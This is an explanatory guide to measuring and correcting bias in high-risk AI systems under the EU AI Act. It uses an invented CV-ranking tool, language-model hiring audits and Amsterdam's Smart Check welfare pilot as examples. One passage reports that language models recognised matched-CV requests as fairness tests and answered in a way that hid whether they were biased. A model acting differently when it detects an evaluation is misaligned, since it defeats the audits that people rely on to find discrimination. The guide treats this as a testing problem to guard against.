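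A tool with more than two outputs needs a further check. Suppose that, out of 100 men, it selects 30 for interview, puts 50 on a reserve list and rejects 20, while for 100 women the figures are 30, 20 and 50. Comparing only "interview" with "everything else" would show no difference between the groups, although the tool rejects women two and a half times as often as men. Grazioso and colleagues warn that reducing several categories to two hides such disparities, and have published software that compares all the categories at once.

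### Why the measures conflict

Two equations connect the measures. If *p* is the share of a group that is qualified, then:

selection rate = *p* × true positive rate + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate

precision = *p* × true positive rate ÷ selection rate

In the test, 50% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified. If the tool had the same true and false positive rates for both groups, the first equation would give different selection rates, unless the tool selected unqualified people as often as qualified ones, which would make it useless. Precision would also differ, unless the tool never selected an unqualified person. The table shows what happens if the firm raises the women's true positive rate to 80% and then tries to equalise one other measure.

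| | Qualified and selected | Unqualified and selected | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 480 | 60 | 45% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Women, equal false positive rate | 256 | 48 | 38% | 80% | 10% | 84% |
| Women, equal precision | 256 | 32 | 36% | 80% | 7% | 89% |
| Women, equal selection rate | 256 | 104 | 45% | 80% | 22% | 71% |

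Even a perfect tool would not remove the whole conflict. It would select every qualified person and nobody else, which satisfies the last three definitions, but it would still select 50% of the men and 40% of the women.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, an American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. As Grazioso and colleagues recount, journalists at ProPublica compared false positive rates and found that the tool classed Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants who did not reoffend. The developer replied that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups, a standard close to predictive parity. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

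### Which measure fits EU equality law

No fairness measure settles whether a system discriminates unlawfully. Courts decide that case by case, as *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) explains, so a system can pass a fairness test and still discriminate unlawfully, or fail one and be lawful because its use is justified. The article still describes the measures as valuable for identifying risks. Equinet's guide lists the fit between fairness measures and legal foundations among the open challenges.

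The measures are still useful at different stages of the legal test for indirect discrimination. Selection rates come closest to the first stage, where a court asks whether a practice puts a group at a particular disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith*, the Court of Justice compared the shares of women and men who could meet a requirement, without first asking who deserved to. In the invented test, the women's selection rate is 0.71 times the men's, which is below the American four-fifths threshold, and the gap is too large to be chance.

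The firm would probably respond that fewer women were qualified. That defence explains 7 points of the 13-point gap, but it cannot explain the difference in true positive rates, because the tool found 80% of the qualified men and only 65% of the qualified women.

However, equal opportunity has a serious weakness. Like any test against labels, it misses capable women whom the reviewers wrongly marked as unqualified. Selection rates do not depend on the labels, so a provider should report both measures.

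False positives matter more when the tool selects people for something unpleasant. In the Dutch student-grant case, the harm fell largely on honest students who were wrongly flagged. An unqualified applicant who gets an interview because of a CV tool loses little. Precision matters mainly to the employer in that case, though a recruiter who learned that the tool's recommendations of women were less reliable might start to give them less weight.

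Conditional demographic parity compares selection rates only among people who are alike in some respect that may justify different treatment, such as qualifications. Grazioso and colleagues liken the choice of that characteristic to the justification stage of the legal test, and warn that a badly chosen one can mask a disparity. Suppose a different tool selects 50% of applicants without an employment gap and 20% of those with one, whatever their sex. If 10% of the men and 40% of the women have gaps, the tool selects 47% of the men and 38% of the women. If the provider compares only applicants with the same employment pattern, the difference disappears. But a court would have to decide whether an employer may penalise gaps, so the provider cannot assume the answer when it designs the test.

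Ferrara offers two methods for investigating an unexplained difference. One tests whether a protected characteristic is still associated with people's positions in a ranking after accounting for their other known characteristics. It doesn't require access to the model's internal scoring. The other measures how much each data field contributed to each decision, then uses a second model to predict the person's group from those contributions alone. If the predictions are better than chance, the system reaches its decisions differently for different groups, even if their selection rates are equal. For instance, a CV tool might reward women for their school grades and penalise them for part-time work, with effects that cancel out on average but still harm individual women.

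### Small samples and combined groups

The firm also wants to know how the tool treats older women. Only 16 of the qualified women in the test are over 50, and the tool selects 8 of them. The best estimate of their true positive rate is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 72%. It comes from Wilson's formula, which is more reliable for small samples than the usual approximation:

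(*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *r* = 0.5, *n* = 16 and *z* = 1.96

If the tool really selected 80% of qualified women over 50, as it does of qualified men, it would select 8 or fewer of the 16 in less than 1% of tests, so even this small sample is reason for concern. But the sample is too small to show that age adds to the disadvantage of being a woman, because the tool selected 66% of the younger qualified women (200 of 304), which is well inside the interval for women over 50.

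To estimate the rate for women over 50 to within 10 percentage points, the firm needs about 96 qualified applicants from that group. A random sample with the same composition would have to contain 12,000 applications to include that many. The firm can find them much more easily by picking out the applications from women over 50 in its archive and having the reviewers assess only those.

Testing many combined groups creates the opposite problem. Two sexes, three age bands and five ethnic groups make 30 combinations. If the firm tests each at the usual 5% significance level, even a tool that treats everyone alike has a 79% chance of failing at least one test, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each test to 0.17%. The result for older women compared with men would then no longer be significant. A firm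 could therefore hide a real problem by adding groups that nobody had reason to worry about, which is another reason to fix the list in advance.

Ferrara proposes using different statistical tests for large and small groups and calculating the smallest disparity that the data could show for a group of a given size. Smaller disparities fall in a "no-power zone", where the data cannot show them even if they exist. When a group has too little data to show a disparity, the firm should record that, not that the tool passed. Another approach, which Grazioso and colleagues attribute to Kearns and colleagues, weights each group's disparity by the group's size. This reduces false alarms, but a severe disadvantage to a very small minority hardly affects the result.

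### What the draft standard on bias requires

The draft standard prEN 18283, the companion to the one on datasets, deals with these choices. According to DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it will cover bias in data and bias from an algorithm's design. Its scope includes bias that the provider and deployer consider "unwanted" under their own specification of the system. This gives firms some influence over what counts as bias, although they cannot use the specification to permit discrimination that the law prohibits.

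The draft opened for public comment in October 2026, so its content may still change. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes its main steps. The provider identifies the groups at risk, starting from the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU Charter. It chooses a metric for each risk, justifies the choice and sets its error tolerances before testing. The results go into a "bias profile" within the technical documentation. According to the draft, providers cannot optimise all the metrics at once.

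The reference to the Charter supports the reading that providers of mortgage-scoring systems must examine them for age bias. But a list of legal grounds may be too general for a particular product. In *MARLA* (2026), a research team tested a customer chatbot for the bank BIL and expanded its list of demographic categories from seven to eleven, using the knowledge of staff who deal with clients every day. The team also had to adapt its software, which could not process the chatbot's conversational answers automatically. *MARLA* recommends recording separately how a chatbot's safety mechanisms behave, because if they block more questions from one group than from another, a comparison of the remaining answers would not show it.

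Napolitano reports that the draft's tests require the provider to show that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming that it is. This changes the result when data are scarce. The extract below, from a possible bias profile for the invented tool, assumes that the firm chose a tolerance of 5 points and accepts a result only if the whole confidence interval lies within that tolerance.

| Groups compared | Metric | Reason for the metric | Gap in points (95% interval) | Result |
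|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | True positive rate | A qualified person who is overlooked loses the chance of a job | 15 (9 to 21) | Fails |
| Men and women | False positive rate | Unqualified people should not gain an advantage from their sex | 0 (−4 to 4) | Passes |
| Younger women and women over 50 | True positive rate | Combined disadvantage may not show in separate checks | 16 (−7 to 38) | Not shown to be acceptable |

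A conventional test would find no statistically significant difference in the last row, and a careless firm would record that as a pass. Under the draft's approach, the firm must instead collect more data or explain why it cannot.

The provider still chooses the tolerance. With a limit of 25 points for the true positive rate, the tool would pass the first row while overlooking more than a third of the qualified women. Article 9 offers some protection because the threshold must suit the system's purpose, and a firm would struggle to justify such a wide tolerance for a hiring tool. But Napolitano points out that job applicants have no right to know in advance which measure and tolerance the firm chose. Any challenge would therefore have to come from an authority that reads the profile.

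The draft requires testing of data and of the system's outputs, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. In the invented case, the output is the ranking and the outcome is who gets an interview. Recruiters can change the outcome by adding CVs by hand or by distrusting some of the tool's recommendations. Testing only the outputs would miss any bias this adds, as in the Dutch student-grant case. The provider often has no access to outcomes before sale, which may explain the weaker wording, but that reason is less convincing once customers have used the tool for a year.

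### Testing language models with matched CVs

Another kind of test changes a protected characteristic and keeps everything else the same. Labour economists developed it to test human recruiters, by sending employers identical CVs under different names. A retailer that uses a chatbot to score applicants could run such a test without deciding who is qualified.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, applied the method to 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 American entry-level job advertisements. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of Black Americans and the other a name typical of white Americans. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a telephone interview. A second comparison used male and female names. The table shows results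 for five of the models.

| Model | Race gap in "yes" answers | Gender gap in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.1 points in favour of white names | 1.9 points in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Not significant | 5.8 points in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 point in favour of Black names | 2.1 points in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.7 points in favour of Black names | 0.2 points in favour of women |
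| GPT-5.4-mini | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names, as economists have found human employers do. In a field experiment, 108 large American companies favoured white names by 1.6 points. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names and none significantly favoured white ones. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against prejudice overcorrected at first and then became more balanced, but they did not test that explanation.

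EU law protects men and women equally from direct sex discrimination, so a preference for women is no defence. A retailer that relied on Claude 3 Haiku in this way would have had a legal problem unless it could show that the preference fell within the narrow rules on positive action.

Average gaps can also hide how often a name changes the model's answer. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest race gap, 3 points in favour of Black names, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out in the average. Some may be reactions to particular names rather than to race, but an applicant rejected because of their name is not helped when the model wrongly favours someone else.

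Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They sent 40,726 requests to five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, covering hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applicants from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions or ranked four candidates. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants scored 0.05 points higher than white applicants on the five-point scale, and the two groups' shortlisting rates differed by 0.2 percentage points.

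The two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. Vohra and Ravikiran used only 12 basic profiles in each field and pooled their results across models, while Gao and colleagues used thousands of advertisements and reported each model separately. The studies had one model in common, Qwen3.5-397B. It favoured Black names by 1 point in the larger test, a difference that could easily disappear in an average of five models.

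Vohra and Ravikiran show how such tests can go wrong. When they gave the models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them all equal. This did not establish that the models were fair, because they also ranked applications equal when these differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. When asked about the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of differing quality. The models then gave the first candidate on the list an average advantage of 0.11 places, at least as large as any effect of race or gender on the rankings. A deployer can reduce this order effect by shuffling the applications.

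They also planted artificial disparities in the data to test whether their method would find them. It recovered a disparity of 0.5 places almost exactly but could not reliably detect one of 0.1. An additional hiring test ruled out a ranking penalty above about 0.05 places, while the limits for lending and triage were 0.13 and 0.23. A provider could run the same check with little effort, and without it a finding of "no bias" may only mean that the test was too weak to detect it.

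The choice of names also affects the result. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier tests, including an experiment by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts. Different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in ways that only partly overlapped, so even the direction of the measured bias could depend on the cue. Researchers usually choose names from American data. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names that earlier researchers had checked against American voter and mortgage records. Tests with such names reveal little about how a model treats Turkish names in Germany or Roma names in Bulgaria. A European provider needs local names and should also vary other cues, such as languages spoken or membership of a community association.

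There is less evidence on age. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models how far they agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring younger workers, and then how far they agreed that organisations benefit more from hiring older workers. Nine leaned towards older workers, mostly because they firmly rejected the first statement rather than because they endorsed the second. A model that disagrees with a prejudiced statement may still give a CV a lower score because it lists a graduation date of 1988. The same article cites an earlier finding that ChatGPT rated older male applicants as better qualified and presented women as younger and less experienced. This would put older women at a disadvantage that a test of age alone might miss.

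Age is also harder to vary than a name. If a tester moves the graduation year back by 20 years, the CV must show either 20 more years of work or a long gap, and either may legitimately affect the score. The tester can instead hold relevant experience constant, fill the extra years with unrelated jobs, and compare the score with that of a younger applicant who also changed careers.

Testing with matched CVs cannot replace the test on 2,000 real applications, because a tool that ignored names could still identify only 65% of the qualified women.

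### Error rates in face recognition

Remote biometric identification, such as searching for wanted people in a crowd, is also on the high-risk list. A face-recognition system compares two images, calculates how similar they are and reports a match if the similarity is above a set threshold. In a false match, the system matches images of two different people. In a false non-match, it fails to match two images of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

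In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the reference study of how face recognition errors differ between demographic groups, covering 189 algorithms. When the algorithms compared one image with another, false match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. With good-quality photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. They were also higher for women than for men. False non-match rates differed less, usually by a factor of less than three. Several algorithms from Chinese developers had low false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the composition of the training data matters.

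These figures describe algorithms that are now at least seven years old, and they varied greatly between products, so a provider needs results for the version it sells. The standard ISO/IEC 19795-10, which BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 19795-10* lists for adoption in Britain, covers how to quantify such differences between demographic groups.

Even small error rates matter when a system makes many comparisons. Suppose a system compares each passer-by with 1,000 wanted people, and its false match rate per comparison is one in a million for one group and one in 100,000 for another. It would wrongly stop about one in 1,000 people from the first group and one in 100 from the second. Accuracy per comparison would exceed 99.9% for both groups and would not reveal this difference, so the provider has to report false matches for each group and set the threshold by the group with the highest rate.

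## Correcting bias, and the legal limits on how

In the firm's tests, the invented CV-ranking tool identified 80% of the qualified men but only 65% of the qualified women. Article 10(2)(g) of the EU AI Act requires providers to take "appropriate measures" against the biases they find in their data, but it does not specify any. *Article 9*, on risk management, sets an order of priority. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The firm therefore cannot just warn customers about the gap between men and women if it could have reduced that gap by improving its model.

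The firm can intervene at five points.

| Point | What the firm changes | When it needs to know a person's group |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The labels, the records or their weights | During development |
| Training | What the model aims for when it learns | During development |
| Decision threshold | The score an applicant needs | Each time the tool scores someone |
| Intended purpose | The jobs or countries the tool is for | Only for testing |
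| Sale | Whether the tool stays on the market | Only for testing |

ISO/IEC's *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024) covers techniques for data and training, including pre-trained models. The European standards bodies have adopted it, but as *Standardised bias?* points out, it is a technical specification, not a standard. Following it therefore gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

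### Why deleting the protected field is not enough

Deleting the field for sex or age is the simplest fix, but Ferrara calls it naive because proxies remain in the data. If recruiters marked women down, a model trained on their decisions can learn to mark down part-time work and career breaks instead.

Deleting the field can make matters worse if the firm removes it from its archive as well as from the model's inputs, because the firm then cannot compare the groups or use most of the corrections below. The firm should store the field separately from the model's inputs and use it only for testing and correction.

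### Changing the data

Reweighting makes some training records count more than others. The firm works out how many people in each group would have each label if the label did not depend on the group, then divides that number by the actual number to get the weight for those records. In the invented archive of 40,000 applications, recruiters invited 25% of all applicants. At that rate they would have invited 400 of the 1,600 applicants over 55, but they invited only 160. Each of those 160 records therefore gets a weight of 400 ÷ 160 = 2.5.

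| Applicants | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 55, invited | 160 | 400 | 2.50 |
| Over 55, not invited | 1,440 | 1,200 | 0.83 |
| 55 or under, invited | 9,840 | 9,600 | 0.98 |
| 55 or under, not invited | 28,560 | 28,800 | 1.01 |

During training, a mistake about an older applicant whom recruiters invited counts two and a half times as much as before. In the weighted data, the invitation rate is 25% for both age groups, so treating signs of age as a reason for rejection does less to reduce the model's training error.

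Reweighting does not correct the labels. Independent reviewers judged 400 of the older applicants suitable. The weighted number of invitations is also 400, but only because 160 of these applicants are each counted 2.5 times. The other 240 are still labelled unsuitable, and the model learns from those labels. If recruiters invited only older applicants who had worked for a well-known chain, the reweighted model would learn that preference more strongly.

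Relabelling those 240 records would be a better but more expensive remedy. The reviewers would also have to reassess younger applicants by the same standard, because otherwise "suitable" would mean something different for people over 55 than for everyone else. Neither method makes up for the shortage of older applicants, who would still be only 4% of the data.

### Changing the training

A model normally learns by reducing its average error. A developer can add a penalty for unequal treatment, so that the model instead minimises:

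error + λ × |true positive rate for men − true positive rate for women|

The developer chooses λ. Setting it to zero removes the penalty, and raising it makes the gap smaller but allows more errors. In practice, developers replace the two rates with smoother quantities, such as the average score of the qualified people in each group, because rates change in jumps and the usual training methods need quantities that change gradually.

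The penalty relies on the labels to identify who is qualified, so if recruiters wrongly rejected capable women, the model will equalise the wrong rates. A gap that closes in the training data can also reopen with new applicants. And a model with good proxies for gender may meet the target by identifying women from their CVs and adding points to their scores, which amounts to a hidden bonus for being female. Ferrara's check on how much each field contributes to a decision could help reveal this.

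### Separate thresholds for men and women

The firm could also leave the model unchanged and lower the score that women need. The table shows the result in the invented test of 600 qualified and 600 unqualified men, and 320 qualified and 480 unqualified women.

| | Qualified and selected | Unqualified and selected | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
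| Men | 480 | 60 | 45% | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Women, same threshold | 208 | 48 | 32% | 65% | 10% | 81% |
| Women, lower threshold | 256 | 72 | 41% | 80% | 15% | 78% |

The true positive rates are now equal, but precision for women has fallen further below that for men, and unqualified women are more likely to be selected than unqualified men. A lower threshold cannot avoid this because it admits everyone in a band of scores, here 48 qualified and 24 unqualified women. Only a better model could select those qualified women without the unqualified ones.

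The change also raises the share of women the tool assesses correctly from 80% to 83%, because two-thirds of the women it adds are qualified. The original threshold was therefore too strict for women even if the employer cares only about accuracy.

The firm could also equalise the rates by raising the threshold for men until the tool found only 390 of the 600 qualified men, or 65%. The tool would then miss 90 more qualified men, and no women would benefit unless the employer gave them the freed places. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a serious objection to judging a correction by the gap alone. The training penalty has the same weakness because it shrinks as the gap narrows, however the model narrows it. A developer can prevent this by requiring that no group's true positive rate falls.

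Equality law does not always prevent levelling down. In *Cresco* (2019), the Court of Justice found that Austria discriminated by giving only members of certain churches a paid holiday on Good Friday. Until Austria changed the law, employers had to offer the same benefit to other workers who asked for it. Austria then abolished the special holiday. Article 9 of the AI Act leaves less room for levelling down, because it requires providers to reduce the risk, and making the tool overlook more men does not make it less likely to overlook a qualified woman.

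### Is a separate threshold direct discrimination?

Suppose a tool requires a score of 60 from men and 55 from women. It then rejects a man with 57 points and selects a woman with the same score. There are two ways to classify this in law.

One view is that the lower threshold for women corrects a faulty measurement. If women who score 55 are as likely to be qualified as men who score 60, a single threshold holds women to a higher standard. Two thresholds would then treat comparable people alike, and the firm would not need an exception to the ban on discrimination.

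Separate thresholds for men and women can also be seen as direct discrimination, because a rejected man would have been selected if he were a woman. Accurate statistics do not justify the difference, since the Court rejected sex-based insurance premiums in *Test-Achats* even where accurate data supported them. The Court does not appear to have ruled on separate thresholds in an algorithm, but this view fits the case law better, and providers should plan for a court to adopt it.

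The argument for correction also depends on what share of men with the same scores are qualified, which the test results do not show. Two-thirds of the women between the two thresholds are qualified. If two-thirds of the men in that range are too, the score means the same for both sexes, and the firm should consider lowering the threshold for everyone.

Reweighting and training penalties carry less legal risk. They use a person's sex during development but not when the tool scores an applicant, so a man and a woman with the same CV get the same score. A rejected man has no right to be scored by an earlier, biased version, even if it would have selected him. The risk returns if the corrected model rewards something inseparable from sex. Extra points for maternity leave, for example, would be hard to distinguish from extra points for being a woman, given the Court's reasoning in *Dekker*.

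### What the positive-action cases allow

If a separate threshold is direct discrimination, the firm needs to rely on positive action. Directives 2000/43, 2000/78, 2004/113 and 2006/54 all have clauses on this, covering race, age and sex in their respective fields. The clauses let member states keep or adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages. They do not give private companies general permission to take such measures, so the firm needs a basis in the national law of each country where it sells the tool. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act, for instance, permits suitable and proportionate measures to offset existing disadvantages.

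National law must respect the limits that the European Court of Justice has set, mostly in cases on public-sector jobs. *Kalanke*, *Case C-450/93* (1995), concerned a post of section manager in Bremen's parks department. As Brems recounts in *Case Law* (1995), management wanted to promote Eckhard Kalanke, but the staff committee objected, and the other shortlisted candidate, a woman, received priority. A Bremen law required this where a woman was equally qualified and women were under-represented. The Court held that "absolute and unconditional priority" for women went too far, because it replaced equal opportunity with guaranteed equal representation.

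The Court accepted a softer rule two years later in *Hellmut Marschall v Land Nordrhein-Westfalen* (1997). The German state also gave priority to equally qualified women, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilted the balance in his favour. As a condition, the Court required that every man receive an objective assessment that took account of all his individual circumstances. It also recognised that equally qualified men and women do not necessarily have equal chances, since stereotypes about women's careers may influence employers.

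*Georg Badeck and Others* (2000), which concerned a law of the German state of Hesse, is the most useful case for a CV tool. The Court again rejected automatic and unconditional priority, but allowed a rule that guaranteed interviews to qualified women in sectors where they were under-represented. An interview gives a candidate an opportunity but does not decide who gets the job. Later that year, in *Abrahamsson*, the Court rejected a Swedish rule that gave university posts to sufficiently qualified candidates of the under-represented sex even when a candidate of the other sex was better qualified.

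A fixed lower threshold for women is hard to reconcile with these judgments. *Badeck* supports it, because the tool only selects people for an interview. But the software applies the threshold automatically, so a man just below his own threshold never receives the individual assessment that *Marschall* requires. If a lower score really means a weaker candidate, *Abrahamsson* is a further obstacle. The threshold would also have to depend on whether women are under-represented in the job concerned, which may vary between customers.

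It would be safer for the retailer's recruiters to read more CVs from just below the threshold, whatever the applicant's sex, and assess each one individually. This would take more time, but they would find some of the qualified women the tool misses, without rejecting anyone because of their sex.

Member states have more freedom with age, because Article 6(1) of Directive 2000/78 also allows them to justify direct distinctions. No comparable provision exists for racial or ethnic origin, and a separate threshold would require the retailer to know each applicant's ethnicity. Article 4a of the AI Act permits using such data to detect and correct bias, but only under strict conditions, and it does not make the resulting difference in treatment lawful.

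### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to correct bias in a model by reweighting and tested the result on real people. From 2019 the city developed the model, Smart Check, to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of faulty applications. They also projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits, and may delay payments even if the applicant has done nothing wrong.

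The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. It did not use sex, age or nationality, and the designers also avoided likely proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable type of model and trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The labels were a weak point because, as the city admitted, they depended on subjective judgement, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and had the city run further tests.

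The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. How the results for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens compared depended on the measure used.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
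| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch citizens were about 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. The disparity was larger among people who needed no investigation, where the non-Dutch rate was 70% higher than the Dutch one. Even if the city had equalised its chosen measure at 13.7%, the model would still have flagged 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who needed no investigation, compared with 26% of the Dutch applicants who needed none, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group needed no investigation.

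To correct the bias, the city gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that had deserved investigation. It did the reverse among cases that had not. When the city tested the new model, the difference between Western and non-Western applicants had almost disappeared. Officials had not tried to correct any other bias, and the disparity for full-time parents grew.

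Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still discriminate against combined groups, such as women with a migration background. The Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had called in March 2022 for the project to end, arguing that checking everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

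The city went ahead with a pilot on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August, while *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, gives April to July. This time the model's bias was mostly against the opposite groups.

| | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
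| Caseworkers | Dutch citizens | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch citizens, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Almost no difference | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch citizens | Women, by 22% |

The model also flagged more people than intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. In earlier tests it had been 20% more accurate than they were. The threshold for flagging an application was probably one reason. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the city set the threshold too low for the pilot and could easily have raised it.

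The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants may have changed since 2021, and chance may have contributed. For example, if the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women and had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be only 1.4 standard errors. At 20% and 24.4%, it would be 2.1, which is less likely to be due to chance. A longer pilot could have settled this, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about twelve more months. But he conceded that the city could not be certain the model did not discriminate, and further testing would have exposed more real applicants to it.

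In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot with such a biased algorithm. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to screening by caseworkers. Its own analysis had found them to be biased against women and Dutch citizens, and nobody had tried to correct that bias. Stopping the pilot therefore prevented a new and poorly understood form of discrimination but did not remove the existing one.

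Providers should repeat all the tests after each correction, with recent data and for every group, including those the correction did not target. A system like Smart Check would probably be high-risk today under the public benefits entry, so Article 9 would require such testing before its first use.

### Instructions and workflows for language models

A company that builds on someone else's language model usually cannot reweight the original training data. It can instead instruct the model not to discriminate, or have it work through the task in several steps using outside information. *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2025) reports mixed results from trying both in medicine.

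Researchers asked five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to invent patients with ten diseases. They told the models to match each disease's actual distribution among racial groups in the United States and to avoid stereotypes. Each model produced 1,000 patients, and all five deviated significantly from the real distribution for every disease. The instructions were not enough, but the researchers did not test the models without them, so the experiment could not show whether they helped.

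In a second test, the models listed likely diagnoses for ten real emergency cases, with only the patient's race changed. Xing and Gouliev recorded where the three diagnoses that experts considered most important ranked in each list. There were eight significant differences between racial groups for Grok 3, four for Llama 3.3, two for Gemini, and none for GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3.

The researchers then built DeepSeek V3 into a workflow. One component searched the web and drew up a preliminary list. Another combined that list with a database of real cases and expert diagnoses, giving the database 90% of the weight. The average difference in rank between racial groups fell from 0.26 places to 0.17, but not every measure improved.

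This is weak evidence that workflows reduce bias. DeepSeek V3 had shown no significant differences to begin with, so there was little to correct. A database of expert answers also makes the task easier, especially if it contains cases similar to those in the test. Recruitment has no equivalent list of correct answers. A retailer that uses a chatbot to score applicants could still give it fixed criteria and remove names from the CVs beforehand. The retailer should then repeat its matched-CV tests with and without each measure, because an instruction that sounds fair may have no effect.

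### The risk that remains under Article 9

No correction removes every disparity, and Article 9 does not require one to. Under Article 9(5), the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable" by the provider. The provider only has to consider risks that it can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, so the invented firm is not responsible under this rule for every prejudice of the retailer's recruiters. Article 9(4) also requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements interact. For example, a correction for bias may reduce accuracy or require sensitive data.

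The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, also leaves the acceptable level to the provider. The text that CEN and CENELEC put out for comment in May 2026 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and provides for separate criteria for individual risks and for the system as a whole. Under the draft, providers should also take account of the state of the art, meaning what experts generally accept as good practice, not necessarily the latest research. The firm could therefore decline an experimental method, but would find it harder to explain why it never tried reweighting. DIN scheduled the German consultation for 11 September to 11 November 2026, and the text may still change.

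The invented firm had set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap in true positive rates and required the whole confidence interval to lie within it. With the lower threshold for women, the gap is exactly zero, but the result would still fail because the interval runs from −5.4 to 5.4 points. The firm needs a test with at least 18% more qualified applicants, all of them new, because it chose the threshold to fit the old data. It cannot widen the tolerance instead, because Article 9(8) requires it to fix such thresholds before testing.

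If the remaining risk is too high, the firm can narrow the tool's intended purpose. For example, if the tool overlooks women mainly because it misreads career breaks, the firm could sell it only for screening apprenticeship applicants, few of whom have had such breaks. This works only if customers respect the limit, since Article 9 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the firm knows that retailers use the tool to hire managers, stating the limit in the instructions will not be enough.

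Otherwise the firm must not sell the tool. If it has already sold it and has reason to think the tool breaches the Act, the European Commission's *Article 20* requires the firm to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the tool, as appropriate. The firm must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers.

A provider's judgement that a risk is acceptable does not bind a court in a discrimination case, and it may help the claimant. If the provider's records show that a reweighted version of the system would have halved the gap between men and women with almost the same accuracy, a retailer that used the original could hardly prove that the disadvantage to women was necessary.

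## Documents, standards and the assessment before sale

In the invented example, the firm must document its work on bias before it sells the CV-ranking tool. These records matter because, for most high-risk uses, nobody outside the firm examines the system before sale. In the other cases, it is examined by a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to assess products against EU law.

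### What the provider must write down

| Document | What it covers on bias | Main readers | Minimum retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV) | Origin and labelling of the data; test metrics; accuracy for specific groups; foreseeable sources of discrimination | Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies | 10 years after the system reaches the market |
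| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Accuracy; known risks to fundamental rights; where appropriate, performance for particular groups | Deployers | 10 years, as part of the technical documentation |
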